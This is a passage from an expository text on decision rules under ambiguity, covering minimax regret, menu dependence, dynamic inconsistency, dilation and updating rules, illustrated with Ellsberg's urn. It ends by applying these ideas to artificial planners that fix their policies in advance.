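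The smooth agent's choice is easier to defend here, but it requires the weights $\mu$. A planner that adopted a credal set because it had no reasonable way to weight its models would have to invent them to use the smooth rule. Alpha-maxmin needs no weights over models and would also have the agent sail for 1,000 (with $\alpha = 3/4$, the value of sailing rises from 92 to 305.5). However, it relies on the most optimistic model in the set, which may be the least trustworthy one for a planner whose search turns up plans that its models overrate.

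## Minimax regret

Minimax regret also uses a credal set without putting weights on its members. In the boat example, the agent that follows it sails, and it would still sail if sailing were worth 1,000 under the first surveyor's model. It compares plans under one model at a time. The regret of a plan under a model is how far its expected utility falls short of the best available under that model. For a menu $F$ of available plans and a distribution $p$,

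$$R_F(f, p) = \max_{g \in F} E_p[u(g)] - E_p[u(f)].$$

The agent chooses the plan whose largest regret over the credal set is smallest.

| Plan | Utility, first model | Utility, second model | Regret, first model | Regret, second model | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Bold | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A maxmin agent picks the safe plan, because its worst case is 3 and the bold plan's is 2. A regret-minimising agent picks the bold plan, which is never more than 1 below the best. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, although they lead to the same choice only in special cases. They agree, for example, when the best plan has the same utility under every model, because each regret is then that constant utility minus the plan's own utility.

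Some economists measure regret state by state instead. In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015), the agent compares its outcome in each state with the best outcome any plan would have had in that state, then takes the largest expected shortfall over the credal set. This benchmark is higher because it assumes knowledge of the state, not just of the right model. The two versions can recommend different plans. If the surveyors put the chance of a seaworthy boat at 0.57 and 0.3, the largest model-by-model regret is 26 for sailing and 22.6 for staying home, so the agent stays home. Measured state by state, the largest expected regret is 56 for sailing and 57 for staying home, so the agent sails. The two versions give the same regrets when the set contains every possible distribution, because the largest regret then occurs at a distribution that assigns probability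 1 to one state.

### Savage's reading of Wald

The minimax regret rule came out of Savage's misunderstanding of Wald. Wald stated his worst-case criterion in terms of negative income, which makes it the maxmin rule. But in the problems he treated as typical, the best act in every state has an income of zero, so negative income equals regret. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, recalls that he took Wald to mean the shortfall from the best act until Wald corrected him. Savage called this shortfall "loss". He disliked the word "regret" because he thought it was emotional and suggested that people always find out what they missed.

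Savage thought the version of minimax based on negative income was untenable, and gave the example of a ladder that may be defective. Replacing the ladder loses 1 unit of utility whether or not it is defective. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. A maxmin agent that allows for any chance of a defect replaces the ladder, however well the ladder performs in tests. Suppose a free test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If the ladder is defective, an agent that relies on the test has an expected utility of 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.9, which is worse than the −1 it gets by ignoring the test and replacing the ladder.

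Relying on the test has a regret of 0.9 if the ladder is defective and 0.2 if it is sound. Always throwing the ladder away has a regret of 2 if it is sound, so the regret-minimising agent uses the test. Savage called Wald's rule "ultrapessimistic" in 1951 for ignoring evidence, as Manski (2019) recounts in *Econometrics For Decision Making*.

The example is less damaging to maxmin expected utility if the credal set is narrower. If the chance of a defect is between 0 and 0.3, relying on the test is worth −0.01 at worst, and the maxmin agent relies on it too. The problem arises when the set includes a distribution on which the ladder is almost certainly defective, because a test can't help much under that distribution.

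### A third plan changes the choice

Now add a third plan to the safe and bold ones. It pays 0 under the first model and 12 under the second.

| Plan | Utility, first model | Utility, second model | Regret, first model | Regret, second model | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Bold | 10 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| New | 0 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If the agent can't randomise, it now picks the safe plan, even though it has learned nothing about the world and doesn't want the new plan. The new plan has raised the benchmark under the second model from 3 to 12, so the bold plan now misses it by 10 instead of 1. The maxmin agent picks the safe plan with or without the new one, because a plan's worst case doesn't depend on which other plans are available.

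The choice looks even stranger beside the agent's pairwise choices. When only the safe and new plans are available, their largest regrets are 9 and 3, so the agent picks the new plan. When only the safe and bold plans are available, it picks the bold one. Yet it picks the safe plan when all three are available. No ranking of the three plans can produce these choices, so *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) represents regret-minimising players with choice functions, which list the acceptable options from each menu separately.

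The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that the rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change how an agent ranks the others. Savage illustrated the objection with a customer who plans to buy chicken but asks for duck after hearing that the butcher also has goose, even though the availability of goose has no bearing on whether duck is better than chicken. Manski lists the game theorist Ken Binmore among those who have since endorsed Chernoff's view. According to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), violations are very common under minimax regret, so the table above is not an unusual case.

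The objection still holds if the agent can randomise, although the example comes out differently. With all three plans available, an agent that can toss a coin does best to choose between bold and new with equal chances, which limits its regret to 5 under either model. But Savage showed that even with free mixing, adding an act that the agent never uses can make it abandon every act it was using before.

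He agreed with Chernoff that such a rule can't identify the best act, but he thought nobody had claimed it could. He saw it as a rule of thumb for people who had no usable probabilities, and he thought anyone who wanted a consistent notion of "best" would end up with probabilities again. He also thought the behaviour was natural in a group. A banquet committee about to settle on chicken might compromise on duck when it learns that goose is available, because the goose gives some members more to complain about. This example fits the comparison of a credal set to a committee, but it is less helpful for a single planner that wants to know which plan is better.

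### Which axiom each rule gives up

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, made an early axiomatic comparison of such rules for agents with no probabilities. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, give a version that makes the trade-off easy to see. Both rules satisfy six axioms. Four closely resemble axioms that Gilboa and Schmeidler used (a complete and transitive ranking, continuity, monotonicity and uncertainty aversion). The other two require the ranking to stay the same when acts or states are relabelled and when the same state is listed twice.

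The rules differ in which of two further axioms they weaken, independence or the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Maxmin is the only rule that also satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives and certainty independence, Gilboa and Schmeidler's weaker form of independence, which allows mixing only with constant acts. Minimax regret is the only rule that also satisfies full independence and a weaker condition on menus, under which a new act can't change the ranking of the others unless it is strictly better than all of them in some state.

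Minimax regret satisfies full independence because mixing every plan in the menu half-and-half with the same act $h$ halves each plan's expected payoff and adds the same amount to all of them under each model, so every regret is exactly halved. Payoffs that two bets share cancel out for the same reason when nothing else is on the menu, so the agent treats the two choices in Ellsberg's urn alike. If it measures regret model by model, the bets on black and on red both have a largest regret of 10/3, as do the bets on "black or yellow" and "red or yellow", and the agent is indifferent in both choices. If it measures regret state by state, the bet on black has a largest regret of 20/3, because up to two thirds of the balls may be red, while the bet on red has a largest regret of 10/3, because exactly a third of the balls are black. "Black or yellow" and "red or yellow" have the same two regrets,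 respectively. This agent therefore prefers red to black and "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", which also obeys the sure-thing principle. Neither version explains the choices most people make, so someone who finds those choices reasonable has some reason to prefer maxmin.

*Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (Hayashi, 2008) extended the axiomatic approach to agents with a set of distributions. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) compared several such models and proposed defining ambiguity by failures of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This makes sense because an agent that minimises expected regret under a single distribution is maximising expected utility. The benchmark is then a single constant, so a new option may raise it but can't change how the existing options rank. Menu dependence appears only when the agent has several distributions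 and the new option raises their benchmarks unequally.

*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) treats minimax regret's violation of the axiom as a convincing ground for rejecting it as a rule for rational choice under ignorance. It also reports a theorem of Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz, whose axioms for choice under ignorance include a strong form of menu consistency. Under some regularity assumptions, the only rules that satisfy these axioms depend only on the best and worst consequences of each act. Ignoring everything in between is a serious drawback. Manski replies to Chernoff that obeying the axiom isn't a virtue in itself, so violating it is not a sound reason to dismiss minimax regret. Hayashi (2008) argues more specifically, in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, that a person may reasonably worry about being wrong, and that whether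 a choice was wrong depends on what else the person could have done.

However, the axioms don't justify using the best available act as the benchmark. Puppe and Schlag show that a rule that measures each act's gain over the *worst* available act, and maximises the smallest gain, satisfies a mirror image of the regret axioms. *Maximin Safety* (2015) argues that an equivalent rule is about as reasonable as minimax regret.

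### What regret buys and what it costs

The main attraction of minimax regret is that a model under which every plan does badly doesn't determine the choice merely for that reason. Puppe and Schlag discuss a firm that faces a recession or a boom. Suppose one plan pays 0 in a recession and 20 in a boom, and another pays 1 and 10. The maxmin agent takes the second plan because it pays 1 more in a recession. The regret-minimising agent takes the first because its largest regret is 1, against 10 for the second. If both recession payoffs fall by 1,000, the regrets don't change, because the loss is the same under either plan. The maxmin agent still takes the second plan, since −999 is more than −1,000, and would do so even if the first plan paid a million in a boom.

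Puppe and Schlag add that the axioms for maxmin don't single it out in cases like this. If every possible payoff in a recession is below every possible payoff in a boom, a rule based only on the boom payoffs satisfies the same axioms. The axioms for minimax regret don't single it out either, although minimax regret still depends on the payoffs in both states.

An agent that minimises its maximum regret may also invest only part of its resources. Hayashi imagines an agent that can put any fraction of its resources into a venture that gains $a$ in one state and loses $b$ in the other. The maxmin agent invests nothing, however small $b$ and however large $a$. The regret-minimising agent invests the fraction $a/(a+b)$. With a possible gain of 9 and a possible loss of 1, it invests 90%. Its regret is then 0.9 in both states, because it gains 8.1 instead of 9 in the good state and loses 0.9 instead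 of nothing in the bad one.

If a decision's largest regret is small, the decision is close to optimal whichever model in the set is true, as Manski points out. Savage thought the best argument for the rule was that when cheap observations can reduce the largest regret to an amount nobody minds losing, disagreement about the probabilities hardly matters. A high worst-case payoff doesn't show that a plan is close to optimal, because a plan worth at least 3 may still be worth far less than the best available plan.

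A drawback of minimax regret is that the agent may accept a disaster to avoid missing a gain. Suppose a cautious plan has utility 0 under both models, while a risky plan has utility 110 under the first and −100 under the second. The largest regret is 110 for the cautious plan and 100 for the risky one, so the agent chooses the risky plan. An agent that averaged the models with equal weights would do the same, but it would change its mind if it came to think the second model more likely, whereas the regret-minimising agent uses no such weights. One could fairly reply that a real disaster should have a utility lower than −100. But then the designers have to get the utility of disasters right, and an error there matters more than it would for a maxmin agent, which rejects the risky plan as long as the disaster's utility is below 0.

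Minimax regret can also lead to foolish choices by ignoring likelihoods. Savage considered an even-money bet on whether internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. With no limits on the probability, an agent following the rule would toss a coin to decide whether to bet against obsolescence, which Savage thought was an excellent bet. As with the ladder, a narrower credal set solves the problem. If the chance of obsolescence is at most 0.2, betting against it has no regret.

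### Regret in sequential problems

The regret rule adds another way for an agent that acts over several steps to change its mind about its own plan. In the table with three plans, suppose the agent must first decide whether to take the new plan or keep the other two open. It intends to carry out the safe plan, so it turns down the new one. Now only safe and bold are left, and it picks bold. Hayashi uses an example with this structure to show that shrinking the menu is enough to cause dynamic inconsistency, even if no information arrives.

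Halpern and Leung explain procrastination in the same way. In two days, a student has an exam that may be hard or easy. The following payoffs satisfy their conditions.

| Plan | Hard exam | Easy exam | Largest regret, first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Play both days | 2 | 7 | 8 |

On the first day she plans to play that day and study the next. On the second day, studying both days is no longer possible. If she drops that option from the menu, the benchmark for a hard exam falls from 10 to 4. The largest regret is then 3 for studying and 2 for playing, so she plays again. If she keeps it in the menu, the largest regrets are still 6 for studying and 8 for playing, so she studies as planned.

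Halpern and Leung prove that this remedy works whenever the agent learns nothing new and always measures regret against the original menu. It can also help when the agent does learn something. In another of Hayashi's examples, an investor plans to hold a stock and sell it if the price falls. After a fall, selling loses 7, while holding either gains 4 or loses 16. If regret is measured against these two options alone, the largest possible regret is 9 for holding and 11 for selling, so the investor holds. But selling at the outset would have had a payoff of 0. If that option is still counted, the largest possible regret is 16 for holding and 11 for selling, so the investor sells as planned.

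The remedy isn't sufficient in general, because new information also changes the credal set, which can reverse a choice even when the menu is fixed. Halpern and Leung rule out such reversals with a condition on the agent's beliefs similar to the rectangularity condition for maxmin agents, under which any permitted distribution over what is learned first can be combined with any permitted beliefs afterwards. Minimax regret is therefore open to dynamic inconsistency from new information, as maxmin is, and also from changes in the menu.

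Keeping the old menu also means giving up consequentialism. Two agents with the same beliefs and the same remaining options may choose differently because one once had an option the other never had. Hayashi proves that an agent that considers only its remaining options can't be fully dynamically consistent unless its choices are independent of the menu. An agent could instead predict its own later choices and plan around them, but *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) notes that it would still have to decide which menu to use when comparing the plans it can carry out.

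A rule that minimises regret before the data arrive can also look bad afterwards. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) discusses a trial, first described by Stoye, in which a fair coin assigns each of 1,100 people to one of two treatments. The first treatment succeeds for 550 of 1,000 people and the second for 99 of 100. The minimax regret rule picks the treatment whose successes exceed half its number of patients by more. The excess is 50 for the first treatment and 49 for the second, so the rule recommends the treatment with the 55% success rate over the one with 99%.

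Justifying this choice with a prior that is least favourable to the agent requires believing that the success rates differ by only about 0.023, even though the estimated difference is 0.44 with a standard error below 0.02. Differences near 0.023 matter so much before the data are seen because larger ones would almost always be detected and smaller ones do little harm. The example is extreme. A fair coin would almost never split 1,100 people into 1,000 and 100, so a rule judged in advance loses almost nothing by behaving oddly in that case. But Lim and Park's simulations show that milder conflicts with a standard statistical test are not negligible, especially when success rates are close to 0 or 1.

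One proposal is to take the worst case after the data arrive. For each possible dataset, the agent has a set of distributions, and it minimises its largest expected regret over that set. Before the data arrive, it judges a decision rule by averaging these worst-case regrets over the datasets it might see. The rule it picks is then also the one it wants to follow later. But averaging requires a probability distribution over the data, so the agent's uncertainty is no longer entirely without probabilities.

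### When the menu comes from a search

Economists usually take the menu as given, but a planner that searches for policies builds its own menu as it goes. Under minimax regret, how long it searches can affect its choice among plans it has already found. In the running example, the planner picks bold after finding two plans and switches to safe after finding a third. Suppose it then finds a fourth plan, which pays 14 under the first model and 0 under the second. The largest regrets become 11 for safe, 10 for bold, 14 for the third plan and 12 for the fourth, so the planner switches back to bold. It switched each time because it found a new plan, although it chose neither of the new plans.

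The final choice can also depend on the order in which the planner eliminates options, which Hayashi identifies as the source of Chernoff's objection. Minimax regret recommends the safe plan when the first three plans are considered together. But a planner that compared them two at a time and kept the winner would never end up with the safe plan, because it loses to each of the others. The planner can still discard a plan that it would not choose and that is not strictly best under any model, because removing it leaves the benchmarks unchanged.

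Halpern and Leung's definitions suggest a more thorough solution, because they allow the menu that sets the benchmark to differ from the menu the agent chooses from. A planner could solve each model separately, once, to find the best value achievable under it, and measure every candidate against those values. Adding or removing candidates would then not change how the planner ranked the rest. However, this requires solving a full planning problem for every model, and an approximate solver may set the benchmark too low.

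A solver that works well can set the benchmark for regret too high. Suppose the second model is wrong about the plan it values at 12, which is really worth 1. With the correct value, a regret-minimising planner would pick bold from the three plans. The error makes it pick safe, even though it rejects the overrated plan. The same error makes no difference to a maxmin planner, because the overrated plan is still worth 0 under the first model.

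## Dynamic inconsistency and the refusal of information

A maxmin agent can abandon its plan because it has learned something, even if it knew all along what it might learn. Unlike a regret-minimising agent, it won't abandon the plan just because it has fewer options. An agent that expects new information to change its plan may prefer not to look at the evidence, and some critics consider that reason enough to reject the rule.

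### What the sure-thing principle secures

An agent is dynamically consistent if the plan it judges best at the start is still the one it judges best at every later point the plan leads to. It is consequentialist if each later choice depends only on what can still happen, and not on branches already ruled out. (The ethical doctrine called consequentialism is unrelated.)

An expected utility maximiser has both properties. Suppose it will learn whether an event $E$ has happened. Under a single distribution $p$, the expected utility of a plan $f$ splits into two parts:

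$$E_p[u(f)] = p(E)\,E_p[u(f) \mid E] + p(\text{not } E)\,E_p[u(f) \mid \text{not } E].$$

If two plans differ only in what the agent does after $E$, they have the same outcomes when $E$ does not happen. Whatever those outcomes are, the agent therefore ranks the plans in advance by their expected utility given $E$, and it will rank them the same way once it knows that $E$ has happened.

Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* reaches the same conclusion from Savage's sure-thing principle without using probabilities. We can find out which of two options an agent prefers given $E$ by giving both the same outcomes outside $E$ and asking which one the agent prefers in advance. This procedure defines a preference only if the answer doesn't depend on the shared outcomes, which is exactly what the sure-thing principle requires. Conversely, an agent obeys the principle if it is consequentialist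 and dynamically consistent, and cares only about the outcome each plan yields in each state.

An agent that makes Ellsberg's choices must therefore give up consequentialism, dynamic consistency, or both. Take the urn with 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow. Someone draws a ball, and if it isn't yellow, they tell the agent so and let it bet on black or red. If a yellow ball pays nothing, the agent plans to bet on black, because it knows the chance of drawing black. If a yellow ball pays 10, it plans to bet on red, because it then wins on exactly 60 balls. Once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, it faces the same two bets in both cases, so consequentialism requires it to make the same choice in both, while dynamic consistency requires it to follow its plans and bet on black in the first case and red in the second.

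Siniscalchi argues that a theory can have at most two of three properties in full: allowing every attitude to ambiguity, consequentialism, and dynamic consistency. Economists have tried all three pairs. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider limit the attitudes to ambiguity by requiring the credal set to be rectangular. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff give up consequentialism by letting later choices depend on branches not taken. Siniscalchi gives up dynamic consistency by letting the agent change its mind. A maxmin agent will sometimes do so if it uses prior-by-prior updating, which conditions every distribution in the credal set on the evidence by Bayes' rule and keeps the resulting set.

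### A prediction that gets worse with data

Grünwald and Halpern give a small example of such a change of mind. An agent observes $X$ and then predicts $Y$, each of which is 0 or 1. It loses 1 if the prediction is wrong. It knows that $Y$ is 1 with probability 2/3 but has no idea how $Y$ is related to $X$, so its credal set contains every joint distribution that gives $Y = 1$ a probability of 2/3.

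The best plan in advance is to ignore $X$ and always predict 1. This has an expected loss of 1/3 under every distribution in the set. No plan can guarantee a smaller loss, because $X$ and $Y$ may be independent, in which case knowing $X$ doesn't help.

Now suppose the agent observes $X = 0$ and updates prior by prior. Under some of its distributions $Y$ is certain to be 0 when $X$ is 0, under others it is certain to be 1, and the rest cover everything in between. The chance that $Y = 1$ could now be anything from 0 to 1. If the agent predicts 1 with probability $q$, its worst-case expected loss is

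$$\max\{q,\; 1 - q\},$$

where $q$ is the loss if $Y$ is certain to be 0 and $1 - q$ is the loss if $Y$ is certain to be 1. The maximum is smallest at $q = 1/2$, so the agent tosses a fair coin and has an expected loss of 1/2. It does the same if it observes $X = 1$. So it can tell before observing anything that it will end up tossing the coin. Under every distribution it started with, the coin has an expected loss of 1/2 and the abandoned plan has an expected loss of 1/3.

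The agent goes wrong because it updates first and takes the worst case afterwards, which lets it assume the worst after either observation, even though both assumptions can't be true together. Under any one distribution, the probability that $Y = 0$ and $X = 0$ and the probability that $Y = 0$ and $X = 1$ must add up to 1/3. If $Y$ were certain to be 0 after $X = 0$, then $X = 0$ could occur at most a third of the time, and after $X = 1$, $Y$ would have to be 1 more often than not.

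The widening of the agent's beliefs is called dilation. The statistician Peter Walley illustrated it with a fair coin that someone tosses twice, where the second toss may depend on the first in any way. For example, the two tosses might always match or always differ. If they match with probability $a$, the chance of heads on the second toss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,a + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - a) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

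whatever $a$ is. After the first toss lands heads, the chance of heads on the second is $a$, and after it lands tails, the chance is $1 - a$. Since $a$ can be anything from 0 to 1, the agent knows the chance exactly before the first toss and knows nothing about it afterwards, whichever way the first toss lands. This can't happen with a single distribution. The probability before the toss is then an average of the probabilities after it, so if one is lower, the other must be higher.

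Grünwald and Halpern accept that dilation can be reasonable as a description of what someone knows, since the agent doesn't know what the first toss implies about the second. The trouble comes from combining dilation with worst-case choice. A ticket that pays 10 if the second toss lands heads is worth 5 to a maxmin agent before the first toss and 0 after it. An agent that didn't think ahead would buy the ticket for 4 and then sell it for 1, losing 3 for certain.

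### When nature chooses the distribution

Grünwald and Halpern argue that the prediction problem involves no real inconsistency, because the two answers solve two different games. In both games nature picks a distribution from the credal set to maximize the agent's loss, but in one it picks before $X$ is revealed and in the other it picks afterwards. The table gives the largest expected loss of each strategy.

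| Strategy | Nature picks before $X$ is revealed | Nature picks after $X$ is revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If nature picks the distribution first, always predicting 1 is the right strategy both before and after the agent sees $X$. If nature picks second, it can choose a distribution under which $Y$ is certain to be 0 given the observed value of $X$, so flipping the coin is the right strategy at both times. Grünwald and Halpern prove that, in every problem with finitely many actions and observations, the best advance plan is an equilibrium strategy when nature picks first, and the best choice after prior-by-prior updating is an equilibrium strategy when nature picks second. The agent changes its mind only if it plans for one game and then acts as if it were playing the other.

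Their analysis also explains how information can hurt the agent. When nature chooses after $X$ is revealed, both players learn its value, which may be more useful to nature. The agent may then be better off if neither does.

Grünwald and Halpern point out that most agents don't face an opponent and just don't know which distribution is correct. If the correct distribution is a fixed fact, like the contents of an urn, the game in which nature chooses the distribution before the agent observes anything seems the better description. An agent that updates prior by prior is then protecting itself against a distribution chosen after the observation, which can't happen in that game.

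That protection can have a large downside. Another of their examples, given here with specific numbers, has a credal set with only two distributions.

| | Chance of $X = 0$ | Chance of $Y = 1$ if $X = 0$ | Chance of $Y = 1$ if $X = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Second distribution | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Both distributions make $Y = 1$ almost certain overall, so an agent that always predicts 1 is wrong about 2% of the time. If the agent sees $X = 0$ and updates prior by prior, it puts the chance of $Y = 1$ at either 0.99 or 0.01, so it tosses a coin and is wrong half the time. Yet $X = 0$ was 99 times as likely under the first distribution as under the second. If the distribution was fixed before $X$ was drawn, the agent should be nearly sure that it was the first one.

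### Updating that discards some distributions

Prior-by-prior updating makes no such inference. It keeps every distribution that gave the observation a positive probability, however small. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, compares it with two alternatives. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability, and conditions those. Partial Bayesian updating, which Kovach proposes, is a compromise. After an event $A$, the agent keeps a distribution $p$ if

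$$p(A) \ge \rho \cdot \max_{q \in \mathcal{M}} q(A),$$

where the threshold $\rho$ is between 0 and 1 and may depend on the event. A threshold of 0 gives prior-by-prior updating and a threshold of 1 gives maximum-likelihood updating.

An agent who uses maximum-likelihood updating follows the advance plan in Grünwald and Halpern's prediction problem. After observing $X = 0$, the agent keeps only the distributions that made $X = 0$ certain. Under these, $Y$ is still 1 with probability 2/3, so the agent predicts 1 as planned. But this rule doesn't help with Walley's coin, because every distribution gives the first toss the same chance of landing heads, so the agent discards none of them.

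No other updating rule that uses only the credal set and the event can solve the problem in general either, because the argument about the urn didn't assume a particular way of updating. For instance, after "not yellow", maximum-likelihood updating leaves only the distribution on which the urn has no yellow balls, so red has a chance of 2/3 and the agent bets on red. This was its plan if yellow pays 10, but if yellow pays nothing, it had planned to bet on black.

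Inference about the distributions can even change a person's mind by itself. Kovach describes an urn with red, blue and yellow balls whose composition is one of the following, or a mixture of them.

| Composition | Red | Blue | Yellow | Chance of "not yellow" | Chance of red given "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
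| Third | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

At the start, a maxmin agent prefers a bet on blue, whose chance is at least 0.2, to a bet on red, whose chance may be only 0.1. After it learns "not yellow", prior-by-prior updating makes it indifferent, because either colour could have a chance as low as 0.25. Maximum-likelihood updating also makes it indifferent, since only the first composition survives. With a threshold of 1/2, the agent discards the third composition and mixtures close to it. The chance of red is then at least 0.3 and that of blue at least 0.25, so the agent now prefers red. Kovach thinks this reversal is reasonable, because red was a poor bet mainly due to the third composition, which made "not yellow" unlikely.

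### The staged urn

The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein take such reversals as evidence that Ellsberg's choices are irrational. They make this argument in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), which appeared in a journal as *The ambiguity aversion literature* (2009). They ask whether someone who understood what the choices lead to over time would be embarrassed by them. The test comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler, who called an action rational for a person if analyzing the decision, without new information, would not make the person regret it.

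The main example is the version of the urn in which a yellow ball pays 10. If the ball isn't yellow, the agent learns this and bets on black or red.

| Plan | Black | Red | Yellow | Value at the start | Value after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10/3 | 10/3 |
| Bet on red | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20/3 | 0 |

A maxmin agent plans to bet on red, which is worth 20/3. Suppose it then hears that the ball isn't yellow and updates prior by prior. If $r$ is the original chance of red, the chance of black is now

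$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + r},$$

which ranges from 1/3 (at $r = 2/3$) to 1 (at $r = 0$). The bet on black is worth 10/3, and the bet on red is worth nothing because the urn may have no red balls. The agent switches to black. Over the whole problem it wins on black or yellow, which was worth only 10/3 at the start. The announcement has removed yellow as a hedge.

The outcome depends on whether the agent foresees the switch. Suppose it can have an ordinary bet on "black or yellow" for free or pay 1 to enter the staged problem. A naive agent, which expects to carry out its plan, values the staged problem at 20/3 − 1 = 5.67 and the ordinary bet at 3.33, so it pays. It then switches to black and ends up with 9 if the ball is black or yellow and −1 if it is red, whereas the free bet would have given it 10 or 0. It is 1 unit worse off whatever the colour of the ball, so it has chosen a dominated plan.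 It would make the same mistake for any fee below 10/3.

A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and plans around them. It knows that it will switch to black if it hears "not yellow", so it values the staged problem at 10/3. If it is offered the same bets without the announcement, it can bet on "red or yellow" and will have no reason to switch, so it values this version at 20/3. It would therefore pay up to 10/3 to avoid the announcement.

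Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who chose not to look at all the available data should be embarrassed. They find this behaviour especially strange in an ambiguity-averse agent. A common reason for modelling ambiguity is that people lack reliable information, so one would expect them to value information more. They consider the other responses to dynamic inconsistency just as bad. For example, an agent that stays consistent by giving up consequentialism will, they object, let sunk costs affect its choices.

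### Ignorance or commitment

Siniscalchi replies that the sophisticated agent is paying to make its final choice with its current preferences, not to avoid information. Removing the announcement from the staged problem has both effects. Siniscalchi compares the agent to someone who prefers an even chance of 10 or nothing to a certain 2. That preference doesn't show that the person likes risk, because the gamble also has a much higher average payoff.

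To isolate the agent's attitude to information, one has to let it commit to any plan. Information then can't make it worse off, because it can commit to a plan that ignores the information. If it still preferred not to know, it would be averse to information itself. The maxmin agent has no such aversion. When it can commit, it values a bet on "red or yellow" at 20/3 with or without the announcement, so it is indifferent between the two versions.

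In that example the information is useless even to an agent that can commit, so Siniscalchi changes the payoffs to make it useful. The agent can choose without information between a bet on "black or yellow", which is worth 10/3, and a bet on red alone, which is worth 0. Or it can learn whether the ball is yellow before choosing between the same bets. With commitment, it would plan to bet on "black or yellow" if the ball is yellow and on red if it isn't. This plan wins on red or yellow and is worth 20/3, so the information adds 10/3. Without commitment, the agent would again switch to black after learning that the ball isn't yellow, and would end up with 10/3, the same as without the information. In another of Siniscalchi's examples, the information keeps some of its value even without commitment.

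Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated the appeal to commitment. They accept that a player in a game may want to commit in order to influence an opponent, and that a smoker may throw away cigarettes because reasoning won't stop the craving. But they argue that an ambiguity-averse agent's conflict with its later self comes from how it has chosen to represent its uncertainty, so it can change the representation if it dislikes the results.

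Siniscalchi answers that a credal set and an updating rule are only a theorist's description of the agent's preferences. An agent who doesn't like what a rule recommends can drop the rule. But if they have thought about their preferences and still want to bet on black after hearing "not yellow", it makes sense for them to plan around that preference, as the smoker does. In Siniscalchi's view, critics who object to this are expressing their own taste for dynamic consistency, not a principle of rationality.

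In *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) credit Truman Bewley, Gilboa and Schmeidler with exposing important weaknesses in the foundations of economics and game theory. They agree that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them. So they accept much of the motivation for theories of ambiguity, but reject Ellsberg's choices as a model of rational behaviour.

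Siniscalchi seems right that the agent is buying protection against its own later choice. The argument that information can't hurt an agent that can commit doesn't depend on the details of the urn. But the agent still has to pay 10/3 for this protection, which an expected utility maximiser would never have to do. Whether this counts against the maxmin rule depends on whether the agent's preferences are fixed. Siniscalchi's defence works best for a person who has reflected and can't be talked out of the preference for black. It is weaker for an artificial planner, because its designers chose the rule and could have chosen another.

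Planning around one's later choices also has a drawback that doesn't appear in the urn example. Fan, He and Wu (2025), in *Dynamic Asset Pricing with α-MEU Model*, use this approach for an investor who follows the alpha-maxmin rule. They treat the investor at different times as different players in a game and look for a strategy that none of these players wants to depart from. The investor can carry out such a strategy, but Fan and colleagues note that it isn't optimal by the investor's preferences at any time.

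### Machines that can bind themselves

A person who plans to bet on red may be unable to make sure that they do, but a machine can compute a complete policy at the start, store it and follow it without applying the maxmin rule again. In the staged urn, such a machine bets on red after hearing "not yellow" and gets the full 20/3. It doesn't choose a dominated plan, because it never switches. It also has no reason to pay to avoid information, since it could have chosen a policy that ignores it. In the prediction problem, it always predicts 1.

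Binding the machine removes the practical harm in these examples, but is safe only if the unknown part of the world can't react to what the machine observes. In the prediction problem, if an opponent sees $X$ and then decides how $Y$ depends on it, a machine bound to predicting 1 could be wrong every time. The coin toss would limit its expected loss to 1/2. The designers therefore have to decide which of Grünwald and Halpern's games the machine is playing, much as they had to decide whether nature could see the result of Raiffa's coin toss.

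A bound machine also gives up consequentialism in its behaviour. Suppose two machines have the same credal set, but one is switched on before the announcement that the ball isn't yellow and the other just after it. The first bets on red because that was its policy, while the second computes a new policy and bets on black, although both have the same information and available bets. Someone also has to choose when a machine fixes its policy, because the policy can depend on that timing.

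Planning everything in advance can also take a lot of computation. A policy may need a separate action for every possible sequence of observations, and 20 yes-or-no observations allow more than a million sequences. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that a Bayesian agent can wait for the observations and work out the best action only for the sequence that occurs, which may be exponentially simpler. Dynamic consistency guarantees that the answer will be the same as if it had planned everything in advance. A maxmin planner that replans at each step to save computation has no such guarantee unless its credal set is rectangular. If it updates prior by prior, it can behave like the naive agent in the staged urn, even though its designers never intended it to abandon a plan.

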